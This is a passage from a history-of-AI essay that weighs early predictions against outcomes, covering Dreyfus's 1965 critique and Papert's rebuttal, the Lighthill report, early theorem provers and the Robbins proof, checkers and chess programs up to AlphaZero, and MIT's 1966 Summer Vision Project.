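Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote the period's most detailed criticism of AI for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began with Simon and Newell's four predictions, which had two years left to come true, and compared them with progress in four fields.

- In games, Samuel's checkers program had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs had hardly improved in nine years. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves.
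- In problem solving, the Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. By 1963 none had.
- In translation, researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years, and learned mainly that language was more complicated than anyone had suspected.
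- In pattern recognition, programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to read hand-printed letters. With few exceptions, though, a person had to tell them which features to look for.

Dreyfus saw early success followed by unexpected difficulties in most of these cases. *AI prediction case study 2* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2013) notes that he was using the outside view and correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too.

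### Three abilities that programs lacked

According to Dreyfus, people avoid these difficulties because they handle information in three ways that programs did not.

Fringe consciousness is awareness of things at the edge of one's attention. Newell and Simon had published a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then worked through possible moves and replies. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the working through "counting out". Programs could count out, but the three programmers estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions per move, too few to find the undefended piece by checking everything. Simon supposed that the player had searched unconsciously, using good rules of thumb. Dreyfus asked why, in that case, the player would abandon a fast and accurate unconscious search at that point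 for a slow conscious one.

Telling the essential from the accidental means seeing which features of a problem matter. A program by Newell, Shaw and Simon planned its proofs by first solving a simplified problem, which ignored the changes made by four of its twelve rules for rewriting formulas, such as the rule that swaps the two halves of an expression. But the researchers had decided which rules were inessential before the program ran, and Dreyfus thought this decision was the part that took insight. A second program could make the decision only if it had its own standard of what matters. Someone would have to supply that standard or write a third program to find it, and so on without end.

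Tolerating ambiguity means making a meaning only as exact as the situation requires. A child told "Stand near me" in a crowd would press close, but a fellow scientist told the same thing at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, might stand a mile away. Neither needs a precise distance. Dreyfus argued that a program that had to fix every meaning exactly would face a circular task, because each word's meaning depends on its context, and the context consists of other words.

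He thought that recognizing faces or artistic styles required all three abilities at once. People recognize an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, though there may be no features that all Cézannes share.

Dreyfus rejected the idea that a machine could learn these three abilities instead of being programmed with them. Suppose someone points at a table and says "brown" to a child who knows no language. The child can't tell whether the word means the color, the shape or the kind of object unless it already shares some of the speaker's goals and interests. Dreyfus concluded that learning a language already requires the three abilities, so a machine couldn't acquire them that way.

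### Which activities he thought programmable

Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four types.

| Type | Examples | Programmable? (Dreyfus, 1965) | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative: meaning and context do not matter | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Yes | Already done in 1965 |
| Simple formal: exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, reading a typed page | Yes | Done |
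| Complex formal: exact rules, but too many possibilities to go through | Chess, Go, harder mathematical proofs | Only to a small extent | Programs beat the best players at chess and Go |
| Non-formal: depends on meaning and context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognizing varied or distorted patterns | No | Digital computers do all of these, mostly after learning from examples |

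He therefore predicted that progress would continue on simple formal tasks, but that "significant developments" on the complex formal and non-formal ones would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only existing example. He thought the difficulties at the time suggested that "the boundary is near".

Dreyfus also recommended that people and computers work together. He expected that a chess player using a machine to work through the alternatives would be a formidable opponent, and that a mechanical dictionary would help human translators. Both predictions came true, though his critics and admirers seldom mention them.

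### The first-step fallacy

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress in AI as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the Moon. Later writers called this mistake the first-step fallacy. A 1982 Fortune article, quoted by Muehlhauser, defined it as assuming that "success with a simple system is the first step to a practical, intelligent machine". Dreyfus later used the name and credited it to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a critic of machine translation.

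Extrapolating from a first step is reasonable when the remaining steps are like it, but it can fail badly when the number of possibilities multiplies with each step, a problem known as combinatorial explosion. If each step offers ten choices, a program that tries everything must examine 1,000 sequences to solve a three-step problem and a trillion to solve a twelve-step one, so the shorter problem has a quarter of the steps but takes only a billionth of the work.

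Feigenbaum and Feldman had also argued that nobody had ever produced evidence of an insurmountable hurdle. Dreyfus rewrote their paragraph as if an alchemist had written it about turning one metal into another, and it sounded just as convincing. The parody is effective because, if nobody knows of an obstacle, that may only mean nobody understands the problem. But Dreyfus's own inference had a similar weakness. He relied heavily on early trouble when he concluded that AI was near its limits, but neither early trouble nor early success proves how far a field can go.

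### Papert's reply and the game against Mac Hack

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, attacked Dreyfus's report in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), an unfinished and often insulting memo. He argued that Dreyfus got most of his facts wrong and drew conclusions about all possible programs from the earliest ones.

Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus ignored quantity. Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well a computer of a given size could play. Even if the machines of the 1950s had been too small, one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Dreyfus did write that only experiments could show how far newer and faster machines would get, but he never estimated how much difference they might make.

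The division between checkers and chess shows what Papert meant. Dreyfus wrote that in checkers one could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert took seven as a plausible average number of legal moves in checkers and 30 in chess. With seven legal moves per turn, looking 20 moves ahead would mean examining 7^20 sequences, or about 8 × 10^16. A machine that examined a million a second would need roughly 2,500 years, so Samuel's program could not have been doing this. Checkers and chess differ in degree, so success at one was some evidence about the other.

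Papert also named two fallacies. One, the "superhuman human" fallacy, is blaming machines for limits that people share. Dreyfus had argued that a program betting on horses must leave out some facts that could matter, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. But every human gambler also leaves out facts that could matter.

The "unthinkable" fallacy is to conclude that no method exists because one can't imagine it. Dreyfus thought a program could not work out the meanings of several words when each depended on the others. Papert answered with two equations, *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. The value of each unknown depends on the other, yet any schoolchild can find that *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. Papert conceded that ambiguity was a serious practical problem for programs that dealt with speech, images and text, but he denied that Dreyfus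 had shown it to be unsolvable.

In response to the charge that AI had stagnated, Papert pointed out that most of the programs in the report came from an anthology of early papers. The chess program that lost to the child had played only a handful of games and was probably full of bugs. He compared AI with aviation, where the pioneers built and flew whole airplanes, while later specialists made equally important contributions by studying metals or mathematics. An outsider who counted only finished airplanes would mistake this specialization for a slowdown.

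In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and the program won easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with a phrase from the 1965 report, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction, and the sentence's present tense supports him. But he had also predicted that there would be no significant developments in chess on digital computers, and Papert asked whether Mac Hack counted as one. If it did, early failures were a poor guide to the boundary of what computers could do. If creditable tournament chess was not significant enough to count, that boundary was hardly "near", since it lay beyond what most people can do.

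Papert's own expectations were also partly wrong. He believed that intelligence comes from a large body of knowledge and operations on it, so the main barriers were money and the number of talented people. He dismissed as romantics those who hoped that intelligence would emerge from machines that were randomly connected, self-organizing "or merely unintelligible". Modern neural networks start from random connection strengths, organize themselves during training, and are largely unintelligible even to the people who build them. He was right about the need for money, since these networks cost enormous sums.

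### The Lighthill report

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI it had commissioned from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge. He approved in principle of practical automation and of computer models of the brain and mind. He mainly criticized the work meant to connect them, chiefly general-purpose robots and problem solvers. He wrote that discoveries had not produced the major impact researchers had promised in any part of the field.

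Lighthill named the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointments. If a program searches for useful chains of five facts, 100 stored facts give 100^5, or 10 billion, possible chains. With 1,000 facts there are 10^15, so ten times the knowledge requires 100,000 times the search. In his view, programs avoided this problem only when people gave them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and then much of the intelligence belonged to the people. A method that worked on a table of toy blocks gave little reason to expect a machine with everyday human knowledge.

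Researchers answered Lighthill in the same volume, in print elsewhere and in a televised debate. McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had recognized the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and Minsky's 1961 survey confirms this. He also objected that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific purpose, which was to study problem solving apart from any application or any brain. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended this work as basic research. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a chemist who had turned to the study of the mind, thought it was valuable mainly for what it could contribute to psychology.

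McCarthy was right that the problem was old, but researchers had known about it for more than a decade and still had no general solution. McCarthy's second objection is stronger. Lighthill expected the practical and the biological work to join neighboring fields and the work in between to fade. That prediction seemed accurate in the 1980s, when companies bought expert systems for narrow jobs, but it looks wrong now because the leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose programs that neither model the brain nor serve a single application.

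A standard textbook quoted by Muehlhauser describes the report as the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI research at all but two universities. But the historian and AI researcher Nils Nilsson says the field began to boom around 1975, so the British government's loss of confidence was a poor predictor of activity elsewhere.

### Do neural networks refute Dreyfus?

Dreyfus and Lighthill were right that hand-written rules would not be enough to extend programs from closed domains to everyday life. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents, but after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report he judged its criticism of 1960s methods largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, did better than the experts who organized the Dartmouth workshop, which Armstrong and colleagues say makes it awkward to choose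 whom to believe.

A reader of *AI prediction case study 2* objected that Dreyfus was a "baseline predictor", someone who answers "no" to every question about AI and so is right whenever nothing happens. The objection is serious because "no" was nearly always the right answer between 1965 and 1985. But Dreyfus also ranked four types of activity by how hard they would be for computers, and always answering "no" wouldn't produce a ranking. Computers mastered simple formal tasks first, then chess, and ordinary language much later. They mastered Go and image recognition at about the same time, so his ranking wasn't perfect, but it was better than anything the field's founders published.

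Dreyfus was wrong about the limits of digital computers. Muehlhauser suggests that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one running symbolic programs. Some passages support this reading, but elsewhere Dreyfus wrote that machines able to handle the non-formal tasks "could not be digital computers", and he placed his long-run hopes in "non-digital automata". He also cited Shannon as the only researcher who saw that a digital machine can't cope with ambiguity, though Shannon had suggested only that *efficient* machines for such problems might need a new design.

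Neural networks count against this claim because they run on digital computers and can translate, recognize faces and follow loosely worded requests. They also count against Dreyfus's view that learning could not get around the problem. A language model learns which meaning of a word fits its context from very large amounts of text, without a body or a child's interests. In the most common design, many layers in turn adjust the representation of each word based on the others. A program can therefore deal with the circle that worried Dreyfus by going round it a fixed number of times, much as Papert had argued.

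Modern face recognition systems and Go programs partly support Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of rule-based AI. The face recognition systems work without anyone having written down the rules for recognizing a face, which people had tried to do for forty years with poor results. The best Go programs still search through possible moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out", but they also use a network that has learned which moves look promising. This resembles what he called "zeroing in", the human ability to notice the important possibilities without checking them all.

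In a 1965 report, Dreyfus considered two ways to get intelligent behavior from a digital computer: writing explicit rules, or solving the equations for the brain's physics and chemistry. He accepted that the second could work in principle but rejected it as hopelessly slow. He overlooked a third, a crude network that copies hardly any of the brain's chemistry and learns from examples instead. Rosenblatt had simulated his perceptron on an IBM 704 in 1958, but the report's bibliography doesn't list him. A perceptron of that size could do very little, though. Papert accused Dreyfus of ignoring computing power, and it took an enormous increase in that power to show how far the approach could go.

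Dreyfus took neural networks seriously after research on them revived in the 1980s. In the 1992 edition of his book on the limits of computers, he argued that neural networks avoided the main fault of symbolic AI but might not generalize as people do unless the networks had human needs and a human body. This claim was narrower than his 1965 one and harder to test.

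## Chess, theorem proving and calculus

Dreyfus and Papert argued mostly about programs for formal tasks, which have exact rules and are hard for educated adults. Minsky described such programs modestly in his 1961 survey, writing that anyone looking for the famous "mechanical brains" would find a few machines proving theorems "of rather undistinguished character" and a few playing games, "occasionally defeating their designers". By the end of the century, computers had settled an open question in algebra and beaten the world chess champion, though rarely by the methods the first programmers had expected to work.

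### The Logic Theorist and Wang's faster program

Newell, Shaw and Simon tested their Logic Theorist on the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem that would imply it. If a step was still missing, the program tried to prove that next. It used rules of thumb to limit what it tried.

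The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. It found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote a short article that listed the program as a co-author, but the Journal of Symbolic Logic evidently didn't want it, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*. The Logic Theorist was the first theorem prover described in print, but it was not the first to run. O'Leary (1991), in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, notes that in 1954 the logician Martin Davis wrote a program for theorems about addition and never published his results.

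In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote three programs for an IBM 704 and reported the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). One program proved more than 200 theorems from the first five chapters of *Principia Mathematica* in about 37 minutes, all but three of them spent reading input and printing. Wang compared it with the Logic Theorist, which ran on the JOHNNIAC computer.

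| | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| The 52 theorems | 38 proved | All proved, in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | Proved in 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Failed after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |

The computers were different, so Wang's method doesn't account for the whole gap in speed. Its more basic advantage was that it required no guessing. Theorem 2.45 is that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false. Wang's program wrote the assumptions on the left of an arrow and the conclusions on the right, meaning that if all the assumptions hold, at least one conclusion must too. It then removed one logical word at a time.

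1. not (P or Q) → not P
2. → not P, (P or Q)
3. P → (P or Q)
4. P → P, Q

A statement with a "not" moves to the other side of the arrow and loses the "not", and an "or" on the right becomes two separate conclusions. In the last line, P is on both sides, so the theorem holds. Each step simplifies the problem, so the procedure always ends, and it produces a counterexample if the statement is false.

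Newell, Shaw and Simon had dismissed automatic procedures because one would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had picked a particularly bad one. There was no need to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, he wrote, and they had "failed even to kill the chicken". Newell, Shaw and Simon also objected that such procedures didn't produce proofs in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Davis (2011) confirms in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* that this is true of Wang's program. Wang gave it only the statements of the theorems and didn't design it to follow the book's style of proof.

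The objection has some force if the aim is to understand human problem solving, which is what Newell, Shaw and Simon said they wanted in *Empirical explorations of the logic theory machine* (1957). But it doesn't make the Logic Theorist good evidence that machines were about to match human thought. The theorems were an easier test than the people who chose them knew. They look hard to people, who lose track of the symbols, but a machine can prove them by careful bookkeeping. Wang found that even the more advanced theorems of logic in *Principia*, those about "all" and "some", belonged to a simple class for which a complete mechanical procedure exists, a result he called "rather surprising".

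Newell later dated the dispute between heuristics and algorithms to 1955–1965, and thought it had helped isolate AI within computer science. The isolation hurt AI because the people who knew most about efficient procedures for logic mostly worked outside it.

Another of Wang's programs was designed to discover theorems. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 propositions and kept about 1,000 that it classed as nontrivial theorems. Wang was disappointed because his crude rules for triviality left in too many dull theorems. The program could prove statements but could not judge which were worth proving, which turned out to be a separate ability.

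Wang still expected machine proofs of difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future". He also expected computers to check new mathematics much as programmers debug a program. He was more guarded in two lectures in July 1960. The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* quoted him as saying that results "have been slight so far, but better than I expected".

### The Robbins conjecture

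The best-known machine proof of a new theorem came 36 years after Wang's paper. In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington gave three equations from which all of Boolean algebra follows, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins soon suggested replacing the most complicated of the three with a shorter one:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Here + behaves like "or" and n like "not". It is easy to check that the equation is true in ordinary logic. It is harder to prove that the other laws of ordinary logic all follow from this equation and the rules that order and grouping don't matter for +. Robbins and Huntington couldn't find a proof, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski and his students.

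A program called EQP finished the proof on October 10, 1996, as William McCune announced in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996). His group had developed the program at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The successful search ran for about eight days and used about 30 megabytes of memory. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*, McCune ran fourteen searches of several days each, with different settings, using about five weeks of computer time in all.

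Around 1980 Steve Winker proved by hand, using ideas from earlier computer searches, that a Robbins algebra must be Boolean if it contains two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). EQP therefore only had to prove that every Robbins algebra contains such a pair. It did this by assuming that no such pair exists and deriving a contradiction.

McCune wrote that proofs found by programs "are always questionable", so he used a second program to reconstruct this one in full detail and a third, simple enough for a person to inspect, to check every step. In 2001, Grabowski's *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* presented a version in Mizar, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. Wang's forecast about checking had come true, at least for a short proof.

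Sullivan had this proof in mind when he reviewed Simon and Newell's theorem prediction. Good mathematicians had failed to find it, but the theorem matters only modestly to the rest of mathematics, which is another reason to count the prediction as only partly met, 29 years late.

### Mathematics and language models

Progress since then has come largely from language models, which can write out a proof much as a mathematician would. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Olympiad problems are hard, but their setters already know the answers. The competition's graders marked the DeepMind model's answers, while OpenAI had former medalists mark its model's answers.

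Both models wrote their answers in ordinary mathematical prose, which people had to read and judge. A year earlier, DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved three of the six Olympiad problems in Lean, another language for computer-checked proofs, after people had translated the problems into it.

When Lean accepts a formal proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions in the file, and a skeptic can run the check again. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper's title claims, and Lean's check doesn't show whether the theorem is important. A prose proof announced by a company remains the company's claim until independent mathematicians have read it, which can take months for a long proof.

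If a machine proved an important new theorem and mathematicians confirmed the proof, that would meet the "prove" half of the 1957 prediction, decades late. Whether it met the "discover" half would depend on who thought of the question. Research mathematics also seems to have been much harder to automate than the *Principia* theorems. Computers could prove theorems of textbook logic by 1958, but they only became broadly useful for finding proofs at about the time they could hold a conversation.

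### Freshman calculus

In calculus, differentiation follows fixed rules, and a careful student can always finish. Integration, the reverse process, usually requires the student to spot a trick. To integrate x·e^(x²), for example, the student notices that x is half the derivative of x² and substitutes u for x², which leaves half the integral of e^u, a standard integral. A different substitution might make the problem harder.

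James Slagle, a doctoral student of Minsky's at MIT, wrote a program for this called SAINT (Symbolic Automatic INTegrator). He described it in his thesis, *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (1961). SAINT compared each integral with a list of standard forms. If none fitted, it tried transformations such as the substitution above. Each transformation produced one or more new integrals, and SAINT continued with whichever looked easiest.

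Slagle reported in his journal paper of the same title that SAINT had solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT's freshman final exams, in an average of two minutes each on an IBM 7090. He rated the program at the level of a good college freshman and concluded that pattern recognition was fundamental to such work. But SAINT recognized patterns in formulas already typed in as symbols, which is far easier than finding a pattern in a photograph.

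SAINT's result was impressive, and unlike the Logic Theorist's, it came from a test that people take. But examiners choose integrals that can be solved with the methods taught in the course, so every problem had a short solution that used a few known tricks. A student who passes the same examination has also read the questions in English and could probably explain what an integral is for, but SAINT's score did not measure those abilities.

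Later programs relied less on search. SIN, also from MIT, imitated an expert instead of a student and tried to recognize the right method at the start. In 1969 the mathematician Robert Risch published a general procedure that, for a large class of functions, either finds the integral or shows that no formula of the usual kind exists. As with propositional logic, researchers first imitated a student's trial and error, then found that much of the work didn't need it.

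### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's checkers program was more ambitious in that it learned. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine play, to play better than its programmer. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter. The program had to learn how much weight to give each feature and whether the feature was good or bad.

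Samuel's program soon had a reputation for being stronger than it was. Robert Nealey, whom Dreyfus's report called a former Connecticut champion, lost a single game to it in 1962. IBM had described him as one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, who found that Nealey didn't win the state title until 1966. Schaeffer analyzed the game with his own much stronger program, Chinook, and concluded that it was a draw until Nealey made an elementary mistake. Samuel's program later blundered, but Nealey failed to exploit the mistake.

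Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contestants for the world championship and lost all eight.

People nevertheless came to believe that computers had solved checkers. Bellman, who had called Simon and Newell's predictions irresponsible, wrote in 1965 that it "seems safe to predict" that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years. In 2007, 42 years later, Schaeffer's team showed that perfect play leads to a draw. The belief that checkers was already solved also made research on the game harder to fund. When Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's research council in 1992 why it had rejected his funding request, the man began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

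Samuel's program was thus considered an early triumph partly because of one badly reported game. Historians should check whether computers mastered games quickly before trying to explain why.

### How a program searches a chess game

A chess program starts from the position on the board and considers each legal move, then each reply, and so on. The possibilities form a tree that branches at every half-move (a move by one side). The program can't follow most branches to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there, mainly by counting the pieces. It then works back up the tree, assuming that it will choose the move with the best score for itself and that its opponent will choose the one with the worst.

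A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two half-moves ahead means scoring 1,225 positions (35 × 35), and looking eight ahead means scoring more than two trillion.

Alpha-beta pruning, which several programmers worked out in the late 1950s, avoids most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead whatever the opponent does. It then considers move B, and the first reply it checks would win the program's queen. Move B is already worse than A, so the program can skip the other 34 replies.

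The saving is greatest if the program always looks at the best move first. It then must examine all 35 replies to one of its moves but only one reply to each of the other 34, which makes 69 positions instead of 1,225. In general, for *b* legal moves and an even depth *d*, ideal pruning reduces the number of positions from *b*^*d* to 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore analyzed this formula in a standard 1975 paper.

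| Half-moves ahead | Positions without pruning | Positions with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | about 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 8 | about 2.3 trillion | about 3 million |

Pruning roughly halves the exponent, so the same computer can search almost twice as far ahead. The number of positions still grows exponentially, but each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of 35, instead of by 35. Real programs can't identify the best move beforehand, but with good estimates of which moves to examine first, they come fairly close to this ideal.

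### From Mac Hack to AlphaZero

Mac Hack, the program that beat Dreyfus, entered ordinary chess tournaments in 1967 and reached a rating of about 1,500, the level of an average club player. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent, and world champions of recent decades have had ratings near 2,800. Mac Hack considered only the moves that Greenblatt's rules picked out as plausible.

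In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish champion, bet McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. Papert and others later joined McCarthy's side, and the stakes reached £1,250. Unlike the bets Minsky had offered Pierce, this one had a deadline. It shows that some leading researchers believed their forecasts enough to risk money on them. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, from Northwestern University, by 3½ to 1½.

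David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the program Levy beat, had at first made it choose plausible moves to examine, as Mac Hack did. Their rules sometimes threw away the best move, so in 1973 they made the program examine every legal move to a fixed depth, and it played better. For the next three decades most of the strongest programs followed this approach on ever faster machines. Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories with special chess circuits, became the first to earn the title of master in the United States, in 1983. Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988 and Levy in 1989, by four games to none.

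IBM hired the Deep Thought team, and its next machine, Deep Blue, lost to Garry Kasparov in 1996 but beat him 3½ to 2½ the following year. The New York Times, quoted in the mathematician Michael Beeson's history of mechanized mathematics, wrote that the computer had "demolished an obviously overwhelmed" champion in the last game. Six games are a small sample, and Kasparov played that last one badly, which leaves some room for doubt that Deep Blue was the stronger player. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The chess prediction was therefore about 30 years late if the 1997 match counts, and nearly 40 if only the 2006 match does.

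Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, examined about 60,000 and used a neural network to judge which moves were worth examining. It started with only the rules and learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, it won 155 and lost 6. AlphaZero brought back the selective search of Mac Hack and the learning of Samuel's checkers program, which chess programmers had largely abandoned. Both were good ideas, but they needed far more computing power than the machines of the 1960s had.

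### Could anyone have calculated the date?

Simple arithmetic gives roughly the right date for the chess champion's defeat, using the number of possible moves in a position, the growth in computer speed and the value of looking further ahead. Thompson measured the value of looking further ahead around 1980 by making versions of Belle play each other at different search depths. He found that an extra half-move was worth about 200 rating points.

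1. With ideal pruning, one more half-move takes about 6 times as much work.
2. A sixfold increase in speed is about 2.6 doublings. If hardware doubles in speed every 18 to 24 months, that takes 3.9 to 5.2 years.
3. A gain of 200 points in that time is about 39 to 52 points a year.
4. From Mac Hack's 1,500 in 1967 to a champion's 2,800 is 1,300 points, which takes 25 to 34 years. The champion should lose between 1992 and 2001.

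The calculation also fits the years in between fairly well.

| Year | Calculated rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 1,930 to 2,070 | Chess 4.7, rated a little over 2,000, lost to Levy |
| 1983 | 2,120 to 2,330 | Belle became a master, which requires 2,200 |
| 1988 | 2,310 to 2,580 | Deep Thought reached about 2,550 |
| 1997 | 2,660 to 3,050 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov, rated about 2,800 |

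This calculation is weaker than it looks. It couldn't have been done in 1967, because nobody knew then that an extra half-move was worth 200 points. Thompson's own results showed the gain shrinking at greater depths, and testing a program against a slower copy of itself probably overstates how much the extra speed would help against people. The calculation also starts from Mac Hack's rating but uses a formula for full search, which doesn't describe Mac Hack because it didn't search every move. That rating is uncertain too, and an error of 100 points moves the result by two or three years.

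Deep Blue ran on hundreds of chips designed only for chess, and grandmasters helped to tune it. Its hardware was much faster than ordinary progress would have provided. This may have made up for the shrinking value of extra depth, so that two opposite errors produced a good date. A selection effect is also present, because people repeat this calculation for chess, where it works, and no comparable one exists for translation.

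The calculation shows what the early forecasters left out. Without pruning, searching an extra half-move takes 35 times the work, and the same calculation gives a date between 2017 and 2034 for the world champion's defeat. Pruning therefore brought the defeat forward by as much as at least 25 years of hardware progress would have. The programs of 1957 played rudimentary chess, and even with pruning, faster machines would have added only about 400 to 500 rating points in the ten years that Simon and Newell allowed. They must have expected better heuristics to supply nearly all the improvement, but the heuristics of the next decade produced Mac Hack, which played at the level of an amateur.

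### Late, and less general than expected

Chess took forty years instead of ten, so it was harder than Simon and Newell had thought. It was also easier, because it required much less general intelligence than expected. Deep Blue could not play checkers, and it had no language and no knowledge of anything except chess. It spent most of its computation scoring positions that no human player would have bothered to consider. People who believed that great chess lay near the core of human thought would have expected a champion program to be good at many other things.

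Beeson makes a similar point about mathematics, allowing that machines might surpass people "not by thinking" but by brute calculation. EQP's eight-day search and Wang's mechanical bookkeeping both fit that description, though what counts as thinking is open to argument. AlphaZero fits it less well, because its network learned something like a player's judgment. The same method also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it needed exact rules for each game, a clear result at the end, and millions of practice games in which losing did no harm.

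The founders' mistake about what chess required damaged forecasting more than their mistake about the date, because it made progress in chess look like progress towards human-level AI. Anyone who still held that belief when a computer beat the world champion in 1997 should have expected machines to do most intellectual work within a few years. But the best computer translations of the time were clumsy, and no robot could reliably clear a table.

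## Seeing, walking and handling objects

A four-year-old can pick out a cup on a cluttered table, walk over to it and carry it to the sink. In the 1960s, some researchers expected that getting a computer to find and name the objects in view would be a fairly small job. The best record of that expectation is a short memo from MIT.

### The Summer Vision Project

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), dated July 7, was a plan to use the laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". The program would take a picture from a camera and divide it into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". It would then describe the shape and surface of each region and name the objects by matching them with a list of known ones.

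The July target was scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. Each face would have a uniform color or texture. In August the group would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette pack, and then to tools and cups.

Papert divided the work among eleven people. Gerald Sussman, then an undergraduate, coordinated the meetings and wrote the part that found regions with constant surface properties. Leslie Lamport, who later won the Turing Award for work on distributed computing, was responsible for recording which parts of the picture the program had examined. Greenblatt, who wrote Mac Hack, advised on tracing outlines. Adolfo Guzman and two others had the last job, identifying the objects.

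Papert's summer plan covered only part of a visual system and left its second phase open to discussion, though people usually retell it as the story of a professor who asked a student to solve vision over the summer. Still, the plan was to move from plain bricks to cups in about eight weeks, and the group got nowhere near that. In October, Lamport (1966) documented his own programs in *Summer Vision Programs*. Guzman finished a thesis in 1968 on deciding which faces belong to the same block when blocks overlap. His program started from a clean line drawing, so it skipped the step of getting lines out of a photograph. Computer vision was still a main subject when Minsky and Papert (1969) described the laboratory's work in *1968–1969 Progress Report*.

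Papert had noticed one source of the trouble when he wrote that the program could not separate objects from background without much analysis of shape and surface, which was planned for the next stage. A program has to locate an object to describe its shape, but it often needs the shape to find the object's edges.

### Why a cup is hard to find in a picture

A black-and-white digital picture is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness at each point. Suppose a white cup reflects 80 percent of the light that falls on it, and the dark table it stands on reflects 20 percent. Under a lamp of strength 100, the camera records 80 for the cup and 20 for the table, so a program can find the cup by looking for high numbers.

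Now a shadow falls across the cup and cuts the light there from 100 to 20. The camera records 0.8 × 20, or 16, for the cup and still records 20 for the lit part of the table, so the white cup is darker than the dark table in the recording. Each number is the light multiplied by the surface's reflectance, and the program has only the product. The shadow also has an edge, which may be as sharp as the cup's.

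The numbers change for other reasons too. If someone turns the cup, its handle disappears behind it. The cup's outline is a circle when seen from directly above. A book standing in front hides half of the cup's outline and adds edges that the program must not mistake for the cup's.

A program could in principle store a picture for every case. With 400 positions, 10 sizes, 36 directions, 5 tilts and 10 kinds of lighting, it would need 7.2 million pictures of one cup with nothing in front of it, and a different cup would need its own set. People handle all this variation without noticing, which is the difficulty Good had described.

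### Roberts's blocks and the robot Shakey

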